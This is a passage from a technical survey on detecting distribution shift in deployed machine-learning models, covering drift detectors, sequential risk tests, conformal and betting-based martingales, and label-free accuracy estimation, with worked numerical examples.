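Detectors adjusted to avoid false alarms can miss many real drifts. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to adjust each detector so that it raised no false alarms on simulated streams without drift, and then tested it on streams with drift. DDM and its variant EDDM, which tracks the distance between errors, raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, could avoid false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every drift in SEA, a standard simulated stream. ADWIN missed 60% of them. The adjusted detectors also raised alarms on a stream with pure covariate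 shift. The paper counts these alarms as mistakes because an alarm implies that the model needs retraining. If the model's error rate did rise, though, the alarms were correct by Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition of harm.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets into which they had inserted artificial drift. The best were SEED and STEPD, which look for changes in the error rate, and ABCD, which monitors the inputs. Tuning each detector on six datasets and testing it on the seventh worked significantly better than using default settings. This suggests that comparisons at default settings, including the one by Iovine and colleagues, may understate how well some detectors can perform.

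The two benchmarks also count alarms differently. For a gradual drift, Cerqueira and colleagues measure the delay from the end of the transition, while Iovine and colleagues measure it from the beginning. If the transition takes 1,000 predictions and the maximum delay is 500, an alarm 800 predictions after the drift begins is a correct detection in the first benchmark and a false alarm in the second.

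Many papers avoid the problem of counting alarms by measuring the accuracy of a classifier that retrains after each one. That accuracy may be a poor measure of the detector. Khan and Sadaoui paired six detectors with naive Bayes on streams with abrupt drift, and all six had an average AUC of 0.55. On the same streams, ADWIN reached 0.60 with a single Hoeffding tree. An adaptive random forest, which combines many such trees and gives each its own drift detector, reached 0.94. Most of that difference must come from the classifier.

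### Errors that come in runs

The formulas for DDM and ADWIN treat errors as independent, like tosses of a biased coin, but in real streams errors often come in runs. A price-forecasting model that gets the effect of a heatwave wrong will make many errors in a row and then be right for days.

If the correlation between one error and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further step, the variance of the average error rate is three times what DDM assumes. DDM's alarm level, nominally three standard deviations above the minimum, is then only 1.7 true standard deviations above it, so false alarms become much more common.

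Runs also distort comparisons based on accuracy. Bifet and colleagues (2013) argue that the usual way of evaluating stream classifiers can mislead, and point to strong time dependence in the electricity dataset, which Gama and colleagues and Khan and Sadaoui both used. If prices tend to keep rising once they start, a model trained only on the last few examples will predict another rise and usually be right. Discarding old data therefore raises accuracy whether or not anything has changed. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* shows that even a "non-change detector" can improve a classifier's accuracy in this way, and advises against judging detectors by classifiers alone.

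Prati and de Faria measured the effect on false alarms. They shuffled real data streams to remove any order, and set each detector's threshold so that 5% of shuffled streams triggered an alarm. When they restored the original order of two of the streams, between 68% and 99% of runs triggered an alarm. Correcting for the correlation between errors removed some of these alarms. Prati and de Faria attribute the rest to real changes in what each class looked like, which they had not introduced and did not want to detect. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order eliminated the false alarms, but left the detectors with almost no power to detect changes.

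Cerqueira and colleagues also shuffle each dataset before inserting drift, so they know where every change lies. Their results therefore do not show how many false alarms the detectors would raise on data in its natural order. An operator can estimate this number by running a detector on months of past data from a period when the system worked well.

### The cost of testing again and again

Even with independent errors, a team that tests each week's labels at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the team instead tests all the data collected so far each week, the tests overlap and this chance rises more slowly. But a false alarm is still certain if the team keeps testing at a fixed level for long enough.

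Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with simulated data whose true mean is 0.6. They computed a standard lower confidence bound that should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they computed it once, for a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true mean at least once soon rose well above 10%.

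The Bonferroni correction splits a yearly false-alarm rate of 5% among 52 weekly tests, giving each about 0.1%, but the operator has to know the number of tests in advance. An open-ended schedule can give test number i a share of 6δ/(π²i²), which adds up to δ over infinitely many tests. With δ at 5%, the tenth test runs at a level of 0.03% and the 52nd at 0.001%. Another schedule halves the share with each test, leaving almost nothing by the 52nd. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, bounds based on the halving schedule did not tighten as data accumulated. Bounds based on the 6δ/(π²i²) schedule did, but they were still looser than bounds designed for continuous use, because dividing the rate does not account for how much successive tests overlap.

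### A sequential test for harmful shift

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas uses bounds of that kind, and it raises an alarm only when the evidence points to harm. Let R_S be the model's risk on the training distribution, R_T its risk in deployment and ε_tol the tolerance. The test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε_tol

Under H₀ any shift is benign. The operator knows neither risk exactly, so the procedure puts a bound on each.

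For the training distribution, the operator labels a held-out sample once, before launch, and computes an upper bound U_S. The true risk R_S is below this bound with probability at least 1 − δ_S. With n held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

U_S = (average loss) + √(ln(1/δ_S)/(2n))

For 1,000 examples and δ_S = 2.5%, the added margin is 4.3 percentage points. In a simulation with an error rate of about 13%, methods that exploit the low variance of the losses reduced the margin to about 2.5 points.

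Deployment data keep arriving, so tracking R_T requires a confidence sequence, which is a series of lower bounds L₁, L₂, … for which the probability that any of them ever exceeds R_T is at most δ_T. An ordinary confidence bound gives that guarantee only if it is computed once.

The simplest construction again uses Hoeffding's inequality. Let Z_i be the loss on the i-th labelled case, between 0 and 1, and choose a positive weight λ_i before seeing Z_i. If the true mean is μ, multiply together the factors

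exp(λ_i(Z_i − μ) − λ_i²/8)

The product starts at 1 and can't grow on average, and the probability that such a product ever reaches 1/δ_T is at most δ_T. Solving for μ gives the bound:

L_t = (Σ λ_i Z_i − ln(1/δ_T) − Σ λ_i²/8) / Σ λ_i

The monitor recomputes L_t whenever labels arrive and raises an alarm as soon as

L_t > U_S + ε_tol

If H₀ is true, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. When both are right, L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol ≤ U_S + ε_tol, so there is no alarm. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, no matter how often the operator checks or how long the model runs. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually split the permitted false-alarm rate equally between the two bounds.

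In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation with two overlapping classes, the error rate is about 13% on the training distribution and 26% after a large label shift. With a margin of 2.5 points and a tolerance of 5, the alarm level is 20.5%. If δ_T is 2.5% and every λ_i is 0.22, the lower bound is 5.5 points below the observed error rate after 610 labels, so the alarm comes at roughly that point. The tighter bounds they prefer need fewer labels.

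The margin also lets some harmful shifts go undetected. An error rate of 19% exceeds the tolerance, but the lower bound approaches 19% from below and will probably never pass 20.5%. More deployment labels do not help, so to detect such a shift the operator has to label a larger held-out sample before launch.

The guarantee requires a bounded loss. The error rate qualifies, as does the Brier score, which is the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Logarithmic loss does not, because one confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large, and no finite sample can rule out a rare case that dominates the average. For models that predict numbers, squared error is bounded only if the outcomes are. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider bounded outcomes a reasonable assumption for rainfall but possibly an unreasonable one for financial losses.

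The test also works with a relative tolerance, which sets the alarm level at (1 + ε_tol)U_S, or with a fixed limit such as 80% accuracy. A fixed limit needs no held-out sample, so it does not have this blind spot.

### Tests on corrupted images

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on standard image collections with artificial damage. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, fed it clean or damaged digits in batches of 50, and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They repeated each run 50 times. They found no decline on clean digits. The only kind of damage that consistently harmed the network was moving the digit within the image, which a person would barely notice. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them looks worse to a person but did not consistently harm the network.

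The second experiment used small colour photos and a model that returns a set of labels for each photo. The sets were designed to miss the correct label at most 10% of the time, and a rise of more than 5 percentage points in the miss rate counted as harmful. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest was consistently harmful. When Podkopaev and Ramdas made the model return larger sets, the fog did less harm.

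A two-sample test with enough images would probably have flagged all of these changes. The experiments show that the sequential test can identify the ones that matter for a particular model. But the damage to the images was artificial and abrupt, and the correct labels arrived immediately.

### Slow drift and the weight of the past

If the data keep changing, deployment has no single risk R_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas replace it with the running risk, the average of the expected losses so far:

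R_T^(t) = (1/t) Σ_{i≤t} E[ℓ(f(X_i), Y_i)]

The false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as the cases are independent. However, the tightest bounds, which come from betting arguments, assume that all losses have the same mean. Podkopaev and Ramdas use another type of bound that allows the mean to vary. Neither version covers errors that come in runs.

They tested it by raising the share of class 1 from 25% to 85%, in steps of 10 percentage points every 200 cases. The test consistently detected the harmful increase in running risk, but the running risk lags behind the current risk. In this simulation, the current error rate passes the tolerance after 400 cases, while the running risk passes it only after about 950, when the model is wrong about 23% of the time.

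The lag grows with the length of the good period before the change. If a model has processed T labelled cases at its normal error rate and the rate then jumps by Δ, the running risk exceeds the tolerance only after

n = T ε_tol / (Δ − ε_tol)

further cases. Consider a model that receives 1,000 labels a week and works well for a year. With a tolerance of 5 points, a jump of 10 points takes another full year to push the running risk over the limit, and a jump of 25 points takes 13 weeks. Statistical uncertainty adds to both figures.

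One remedy is to restart the test, for example every quarter. Each quarter's test is then set to a 1.25% false-alarm rate to keep the yearly rate at 5%. A change late in a quarter will still go undetected until after the next restart, unless the data that follow it outweigh the data from the earlier weeks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a more thorough solution, which starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm when any of them does. One of the tests then starts right at the change, so good results from before the change don't dilute its evidence. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a false alarm will eventually occur if new tests keep starting. The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations, where δ is the level of each test. A level of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 observations. To guarantee 10,000, the operator has to lower δ to 0.01%, which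 triples ln(1/δ) and roughly triples the number of labels needed to detect a given change.

### Adding labels made by another model

Labels often cost money, and a second model can produce approximate ones cheaply. The danger is that the second model makes mistakes too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to correct for those mistakes. At each step the monitor has n inputs with true labels y and a larger number N without them. A labelling model supplies a synthetic label ỹ for every input. The estimated risk is

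R̂ = η · (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x̃_j), ỹ_j) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) − η · (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), ỹ_i)

The first sum is the deployed model's loss on the unlabelled inputs x̃, computed with the synthetic labels. The other two sums, over the inputs x with true labels, measure how far a loss computed this way is from the true loss. The factor η sets how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels, and η = 0 gives the ordinary average loss.

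Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the synthetic labels on 12% of the unlabelled inputs. On 100 inputs with true labels, it is wrong on 15 and disagrees with the synthetic labels on 11. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + 15% − 11% = 16%.

On average the first and third terms cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the synthetic labels are poor. If they are good, the second and third terms rise and fall together and much of the noise in the small sample disappears. The value of η that minimises the variance is

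η* = Cov(true loss, synthetic loss) / ((1 + n/N) Var(synthetic loss))

The monitor estimates it from past data only, which preserves the guarantee. The monitor then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure to the estimated risks, with an upper bound on the risk under the training distribution, a confidence sequence for the running risk and their alarm rule.

The method needs at least one true label at every step. The cases with true labels must be a random sample from the current distribution, and the unlabelled inputs must come from the same distribution. The method assumes nothing about the quality of the labelling model, whereas estimators that use no labels need assumptions that are hard to check. A poor labelling model can still delay the alarm. The estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, and this wider range loosens the bound unless reduced noise makes up for it.

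Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In the first experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy photos, and the running risk passed the tolerance at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at around step 760, and the method that uses true labels alone raised one at step 800. When the classifier supplied its own synthetic labels and squared loss replaced the error rate, the two alarms came at steps 760 and 790. A method without true labels raised no alarm during the first experiment.

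In another experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice and other questions from existing benchmarks, and much harder questions began to appear at step 200. The running risk passed the tolerance at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with synthetic labels and around step 530 without them.

With one true label per step, the savings were about 40 labels for the images and 30 for the questions, only 5% or 6% of the labels used from the start of monitoring. The delay between the running risk becoming too high and the alarm fell by 20% for the images and 12% for the questions. The savings grew with a better labelling model. When GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for the questions and the monitor adjusted η as it ran, the alarm came at step 450 on average.

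In most of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm. Few operators would accept that, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays for both methods.

### Late and missing labels

All these methods detect a change only after the labels arrive. If a bank learns after six weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, an alarm that needs 500 labels comes six weeks after the 500th payment. The sequential test remains valid when labels arrive late and in batches, but Cerqueira and colleagues consider tracking errors impractical when the delay is long.

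Some labels also arrive sooner than others. A customer may report a missed fraud or a wrongly blocked payment within days, but customers don't report that an ordinary payment was fine. The first labels for any week will therefore make the model's error rate look much higher than it is. A monitor that uses them at once could raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or whenever customers start reporting faster. The operator can avoid this by waiting until a week's labels are complete before adding any of them to the test.

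Labels that never arrive are a harder problem. A lender, for example, never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose 70% of cases receive labels and the model is wrong on 6% of those. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 4.2%, if every unlabelled prediction is right, to 34.2%, if every one is wrong. A shift that affects only the unlabelled cases would not change the monitor's figures. In hospitals, a treatment prompted by the model can also change the outcome used as the label.

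Synthetic labels don't solve this. Prediction-powered monitoring uses the cases with true labels to measure the labelling model's mistakes. If those cases are all approved applicants, the correction may be wrong for everyone else, and the method's guarantee no longer holds.

A random audit does solve it, if the operator can afford one. Let q_i be the known probability that case i receives a label, and let A_i be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The average

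(1/t) Σ A_i ℓ_i / q_i

is then an unbiased estimate of the risk over all cases, because each labelled case stands in for 1/q_i cases like it. The weighted losses are still bounded, but by 1 divided by the smallest q_i. If the lender labels some kinds of case only 10% of the time, a single error can count as 10, and the confidence bounds widen accordingly.

Some systems can create their own labels. In a third experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a mobile phone sent a radio station known test symbols among its ordinary data, and the station checked whether it had decoded them correctly. A lender can audit its model by approving some applicants whom the model would reject and accepting the losses when they default. If the lender approves none of them, q_i is zero for that group, and no weighting can recover the missing information.

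## Accumulating evidence of change with betting-based tests

The sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas keeps its false-alarm guarantee no matter how often the operator checks the data. Its tightest bounds come from betting arguments, which statisticians have also used to build other monitors, some of which need no labels.

In a betting-based test, a hypothetical bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new data point arrives, bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and the bettor expects neither gain nor loss. The bettor's wealth can never fall below zero. If it grows large, either the bettor has been very lucky or the data have changed. Statisticians call the running wealth M_t a test martingale.

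Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how lucky the bettor can be. If nothing has changed,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Suppose 1,000 bettors start with 1 each and stop if they reach 20. The game is fair, so their expected total stays at 1,000, and on average at most 50 of them can reach 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the monitor's whole run.

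### Building a conformal test martingale

A conformal test martingale bets on whether each new point looks like the earlier ones. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in 2003. For each new point, the program takes four steps:

1. It computes a score v_t that measures how strange the point is, such as the size of the model's error on it.
2. It ranks this score among all t scores so far, including the new one, to get a p-value: p_t = (number of scores above v_t + u × number equal to v_t) / t. Here u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
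3. It applies a betting function h_t, chosen before p_t is known, whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1.
4. It multiplies the wealth by h_t(p_t).

The wealth after t points is the product of all the payoffs:

M_t = h_1(p_1) × h_2(p_2) × … × h_t(p_t)

If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every such bet is fair.

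*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a family of bets that increase the wealth when p-values are small. One is h(p) = 0.5·p^(−0.5). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 25, past the 5% threshold of 20. With 99 earlier points, a p-value of 0.01 or less means the new point is the strangest so far.

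Other bets gain wealth when p-values are large, which happens when new points look more typical than most earlier ones. A program can divide its wealth among several bets and shift it towards those that have been winning.

The score determines whether the test needs labels. A score computed from the input alone, such as the distance to the most similar earlier input, doesn't need them, and the test then checks for a change in P(x). A score based on the size of the model's error does need labels. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses an input-only score to check for covariate shift and a score that also uses the label to check for concept shift.

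### WATCH and tolerance of mild covariate shift

The plain test checks for any departure from exchangeability, harmful or not. If a hospital starts to see younger patients whose outcomes are easier to predict, the model's errors shrink, the p-values cluster near 1, and a bet on large p-values adds to the evidence of change even though the model has become more accurate.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) changes the comparison so that the test tolerates mild covariate shift. It weights each reference point in proportion to g(x)/f(x), where f is the old density of inputs and g is the new one. A domain classifier estimates this ratio. The p-value is then the weighted share of scores above the new point's score, instead of the unweighted share.

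Suppose 50 of 100 reference patients are young and 50 are old, and the model's errors are smaller for the young. A typical new young patient has a smaller error than 25 of the young reference patients and 45 of the old ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.70. If 90% of new patients are young, p-values like this recur and the plain test's wealth grows. WATCH gives each young reference patient a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each old one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The p-value becomes (25 × 1.8 + 45 × 0.2)/100 = 0.54, close to the middle of the range.

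WATCH also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When its wealth passes a set level, the program starts reweighting. The two tests together suggest a cause:

| Main test | Input test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| no alarm | no alarm | no shift detected |
| no alarm | alarm | mild covariate shift, handled by reweighting |
| alarm | alarm | covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| alarm | no alarm | concept shift |

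Reweighting fails under extreme covariate shift because the reference data contain few or no inputs similar to the new ones. If every reference patient is under 60, reweighting cannot be used to estimate how large the model's errors should be for patients aged 85.

The diagnosis can be wrong when inputs and labels change together. A label shift usually changes both P(x) and P(y|x), so it could trigger both tests and be mistaken for extreme covariate shift. An alarm from the main test also doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less accurate. If labels became easier to predict from the same inputs, the errors would shrink, but the wealth could still grow.

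Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on medical spending data with an artificial covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 points. The model returned ranges designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. With the plain method, a larger share of ranges contained the true value after the shift, yet the plain martingale raised an alarm. WATCH raised none, and reweighting made the ranges narrower while keeping the 90% rate.

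Another experiment brightened some of the photos sent to an image classifier. When the brightening was mild and more than half the photos were untouched, the plain test quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not. WATCH raised an alarm when 70% of the photos were brightened at the highest level.

The table shows how many points each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift. The first two columns of figures are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for versions that keep restarting and are set to average 20,000 points before a false alarm.

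| Dataset | WATCH | Sequential risk test | WATCH, restarting | Risk test, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The risk tests are those of Podkopaev and Ramdas with the tolerance set to zero. WATCH was three to five times as fast as these tests under the stricter guarantee, but among the restarting versions it was clearly faster on only one dataset. The methods also test different hypotheses. A risk test must show that the model misses more often than before, while WATCH can respond to any change in the scores that reweighting doesn't explain. The plain martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so reweighting did not noticeably delay detection.

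WATCH's false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are correct. It also requires that each new point does not depend on the order of the earlier ones, a condition that early versions of the paper left out. Prinster and colleagues found the omission while reviewing their theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5, and added a counterexample and a corrected theorem. The covariate shift that WATCH tests for meets the condition, so the experimental results remain valid.

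### Betting against a risk limit

A monitor can avoid alarms over harmless shifts by betting on the model's losses. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start from a limit ε on the expected loss. Let z_i be the loss on case i, between 0 and 1, and let λ_i be the size of the bet, chosen from earlier cases only. The wealth is

M_t = Π_{i≤t} (1 + λ_i(z_i − ε))

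with λ_i at least 0 and below 1/ε. The bettor gains when the loss exceeds the limit and otherwise loses. Suppose the limit is a 10% error rate and λ is fixed at 2. A wrong prediction multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a right one by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 1. At 30%, the wealth typically grows by about 16% per case and passes 20 after some 20 cases. At 5%, it typically shrinks by about 15% per case.

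In practice, the program adjusts λ as it runs. It bets nothing while the average loss so far is below the limit, and starts betting when the average rises above it.

This test needs a label for every case it uses, but it needs no held-out sample because it compares the risk with a fixed limit. It tests the risk at each moment, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average risk since monitoring began. A first year of low losses can still delay detection, because the program uses past losses to set its bets. Using only the most recent losses speeds up detection, but Timans and colleagues warn that it also makes false alarms more likely.

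The method can monitor models with an adjustable threshold, such as how unusual an image must be before the system rejects it. A separate betting test monitors each threshold, and the program keeps a list of the thresholds that have not triggered an alarm. If the list becomes empty, no threshold is good enough and the model needs an update. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever one looks best.

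In one experiment, a classifier trained on everyday photos received a growing share of house-number images, which it was supposed to reject. The limit on the error rate and the permitted false-alarm rate were both 10%. Raising an alarm whenever the average loss passed the limit caused too many false alarms. The betting tests kept to the permitted rate but took longer to detect real violations. Among the methods with a guarantee, the test using the multiplicative wealth above had the shortest delays. It also had the shortest delays on two streams with natural changes: satellite images from later years and readings from a ship's turbine as its compressor wore out. On the satellite images, the model's miss rate fell slightly in the second year before rising sharply.

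### A monitor for calibration

A model's probability forecasts can get worse while its error rate stays the same, for example if it becomes overconfident. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) monitors calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For each outcome, his program, PITMonitor, computes the probability the model had given to that value or a lower one. If a model forecasts a delivery time of 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, and the parcel takes 35, the result is 0.84. These results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is perfectly calibrated, but an overconfident model produces too many near 0 and 1.

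PITMonitor ranks each value among all the earlier ones to get a p-value and bets on the ranges where p-values have been most common. It tests for a change in calibration, so it can raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated, but it won't when a model has always been overconfident in the same way.

Farran ran 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 points before a drift began and 2,500 after. The table gives results for PITMonitor and ADWIN, the error-tracking method with an adaptive window, which was run at its default settings.

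| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with a false alarm before the drift | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Average delay, abrupt drift | 77 | 27 |
| Average delay, gradual drift | 189 | 27 |
| Average delay, drift spreading from a small region | 1,919 | 115 |

Both methods detected the drift in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was faster in all three cases and had fewer false alarms, although its 0.9% false alarm rate applies only to these 2,500 points and is weak evidence of the rate over a longer run. Farran's guarantee has no time limit, but these streams include no calibration failure that ADWIN missed. Two other standard detectors, KSWIN and Page–Hinkley, raised false alarms in at least 97% of streams at their default settings.

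### Reference data contaminated after a change

In the plain conformal test, every new point joins the sample that later points are compared with, so after a change, shifted points look less unusual as more of them arrive. Suppose the data change after 100 points and every new score is higher than every old one. The first shifted point has a p-value below 0.01. After 100 shifted points, half the sample is shifted, and the next p-value could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

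The problem is worst when the change comes early, because the sample then contains few points from before it. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an early label shift lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, but only a small fraction of 50 conformal martingales detected it. The plain test can therefore miss shifts that lower accuracy, in addition to flagging harmless ones.

Freezing the reference sample keeps shifted points out of it, but the sample's errors then affect every p-value. If its scores are slightly low by chance, later scores will keep looking high, and the bettor's wealth can grow even when the distribution hasn't changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that Ville's bound does not automatically apply to p-values from a fixed sample.

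Shaer and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2026, the conditional conformal martingale, which charges the bettor for this uncertainty. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, write the payoff as

b(η,p) = 1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε)

The bet η is positive if the bettor expects scores to rise and negative if the bettor expects them to fall. In this formula, p is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, so high scores give high values. The constant κ keeps the payoff from becoming negative. The charge ε allows for the difference between the reference sample and the distribution behind it. A standard choice for n reference points is

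ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the probability that the true difference exceeds ε somewhere. For 1,000 points and δ = 5%, ε is 0.043. The bettor profits on average only if the mean of p moves more than 0.043 away from ½, so a smaller shift can go undetected forever. The total false-alarm rate can be as high as α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% if both are 5%.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) calculates the exact probability of each possible rank for the next score. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If c of the t new scores so far have landed in a gap, the next one will land there with probability (c + 1)/(n + t + 1) if the distribution hasn't changed. With 99 reference scores, each gap starts with a probability of 1%. If 10 of the first 100 new scores land in the same gap, its probability rises to 5.5%. These probabilities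 already account for an unrepresentative reference sample, so the bettor can't profit from it.

### Wealth lost before a late change

A bettor who keeps betting while nothing changes will usually lose money, even though the game is fair, because many small losses balance a few large gains. With the bet 0.5·p^(−0.5), the wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per point. At the start, two p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to raise an alarm. After 100 ordinary points, raising an alarm typically takes 14 such p-values in a row, and after 4,000 points, about 480.

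Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this kind of delay by starting a new test at every point. The restarting version of WATCH similarly starts a new bettor at every point and adds up the bettors' wealth. Because each new bettor adds starting wealth, Ville's bound no longer applies to the total, and the method controls only the average time to a false alarm.

To keep Ville's bound, the bettors must share the initial wealth of 1. PITMonitor gives the bettor who starts at point s a share of 1/(s(s+1)), and these shares add up to 1. The bettor who starts just after 4,000 ordinary points must grow a tiny share to 20, which takes 13 p-values of 0.01 with the simple bet above. Liu and colleagues use shares that shrink more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/(s ln² s), so 10 such p-values are enough.

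PITMonitor's new bettors still choose their bets from the full history of p-values, so a long stable period makes them slow to adapt. In the method by Liu and colleagues, each new bettor ignores the earlier data and divides its wealth among cash, a bet that scores will rise and a bet that they will fall. It sets the division by averaging over all possible fixed divisions, giving more weight to those that would have earned more since the bettor started, so the operator has no betting rules to tune.

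Liu and colleagues prove that the expected detection delay grows only logarithmically with the time before the change, provided the shift is large enough to overcome the penalty. They also prove that no method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this growth.

Their simulations compare this method with the earlier conditional martingale at a 5% false-alarm level. When scores rose by one standard deviation, the earlier method took a median of 24 points to detect a change that began immediately and 216 points to detect one that began after 4,000 points. The new method detected 90% of the late changes within 72 points, while the earlier one needed 245 points to detect the same share.

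Another experiment used a pretrained image classifier and scored each image by the uncertainty of the classifier's prediction, so the test needed no labels. The first 8,000 images were clean, and the rest were severely corrupted. With 1,000 reference images, the median detection delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. False-alarm rates stayed below 5%, except for the plain conformal martingale, which reached 10% in some runs with 4,000 reference images.

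The new method's memory use grows with the square of the number of points, which could be a problem for a system that handles millions of inputs. The method also relies on a fixed score of the classifier's uncertainty, so it can't detect a shift that makes the classifier wrong but leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

### Points that depend on one another

Exchangeability fails whenever the order of the data carries information. A warm afternoon usually follows a warm morning, so a conformal martingale on temperature readings could raise an alarm even if the climate and the sensor stay the same. Ville's inequality does not limit such alarms, because it applies only when the data are exchangeable. PITMonitor has the same limitation.

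The test by Timans and colleagues allows dependence, but its guarantee requires the expected loss to stay within the limit at every step, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose the limit is a 10% error rate and a model is wrong 5% of the time overall, but half of its errors are followed by another error. The guarantee doesn't apply, because the chance of an error rises to 50% after each error.

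If the operator has a model of how the data should evolve, the monitor can bet against that model instead. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) does this for systems such as robots, where each step depends on earlier ones. The model gives a range of probabilities for the next step, and a bet is fair if it has no expected profit under any probability in that range.

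In their example, an agent on a line tries to move right, and under the model, its chance of success is between 65% and 85%. A bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 if the agent succeeds and by 0.4 if it slips back. Even at 85%, the average multiplier is 0.995. If wind raises the true chance to 95%, the average is 1.065, and the wealth typically passes 20 after about 67 attempts.

This guarantee holds for any pattern of dependence that the model allows. Kurečka and colleagues tested their approach on 925 monitoring problems in 23 simulated environments and generally detected mismatches sooner than previous monitors. But an operator of an image classifier or a spam filter rarely has such a model and would have to build one to use this method.

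## Estimating accuracy without labels

When labels arrive late or never, an operator can try to estimate a model's accuracy from the new inputs and the model's outputs. Every such estimate depends on an assumption about the missing labels, because the same inputs can have very different labels.

Suppose a clinic's model predicts flu for every patient with a cough and no flu for everyone else. In its labelled data, 20% of patients have flu. Of these patients, 90% cough, and so do 10% of the others. That means 26% of all patients cough, and the model is wrong about 10% of them all. One winter, the share who cough rises to 58%. The clinic has no test results yet, and the rise has several possible explanations:

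- An epidemic has raised the share of patients with flu to 60%, and the symptoms are the same as before. This is label shift, and the error rate is still 10%.
- Pharmacies have started sending people with coughs to the clinic, and a cough is as good a sign of flu as it ever was. This is covariate shift, and the error rate is 19%.
- A new virus, which isn't flu, makes people cough. This is concept shift, and the model could be wrong about every coughing patient, or 58% of the total.

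The recorded inputs are the same in all three cases, so no calculation on them can show which error rate is right.

The contrast between label shift and covariate shift follows an example in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The paper also proves that an operator can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible P(y|x) in deployment. If two were possible, some label would have a different probability under each for some inputs, and a classifier that predicts that label for those inputs would have a different accuracy under each. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best classifier for the new data.

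If the clinic knew the type of shift, it could estimate the model's new error rate by reweighting its labelled cases (importance weighting). In the labelled data, the model wrongly predicts flu for 8% of patients and misses it in 2%. Under covariate shift, the weights depend on the input. Coughing patients are now 2.23 times as common as before and other patients 0.57 times as common, so the estimated error rate is 8% × 2.23 + 2% × 0.57 = 19%. Under label shift, the weights depend on the label. Patients with flu are now three times as common as before and patients without it half as common, so the estimate is 2% × 3 + 8% × 0.5 = 10%.

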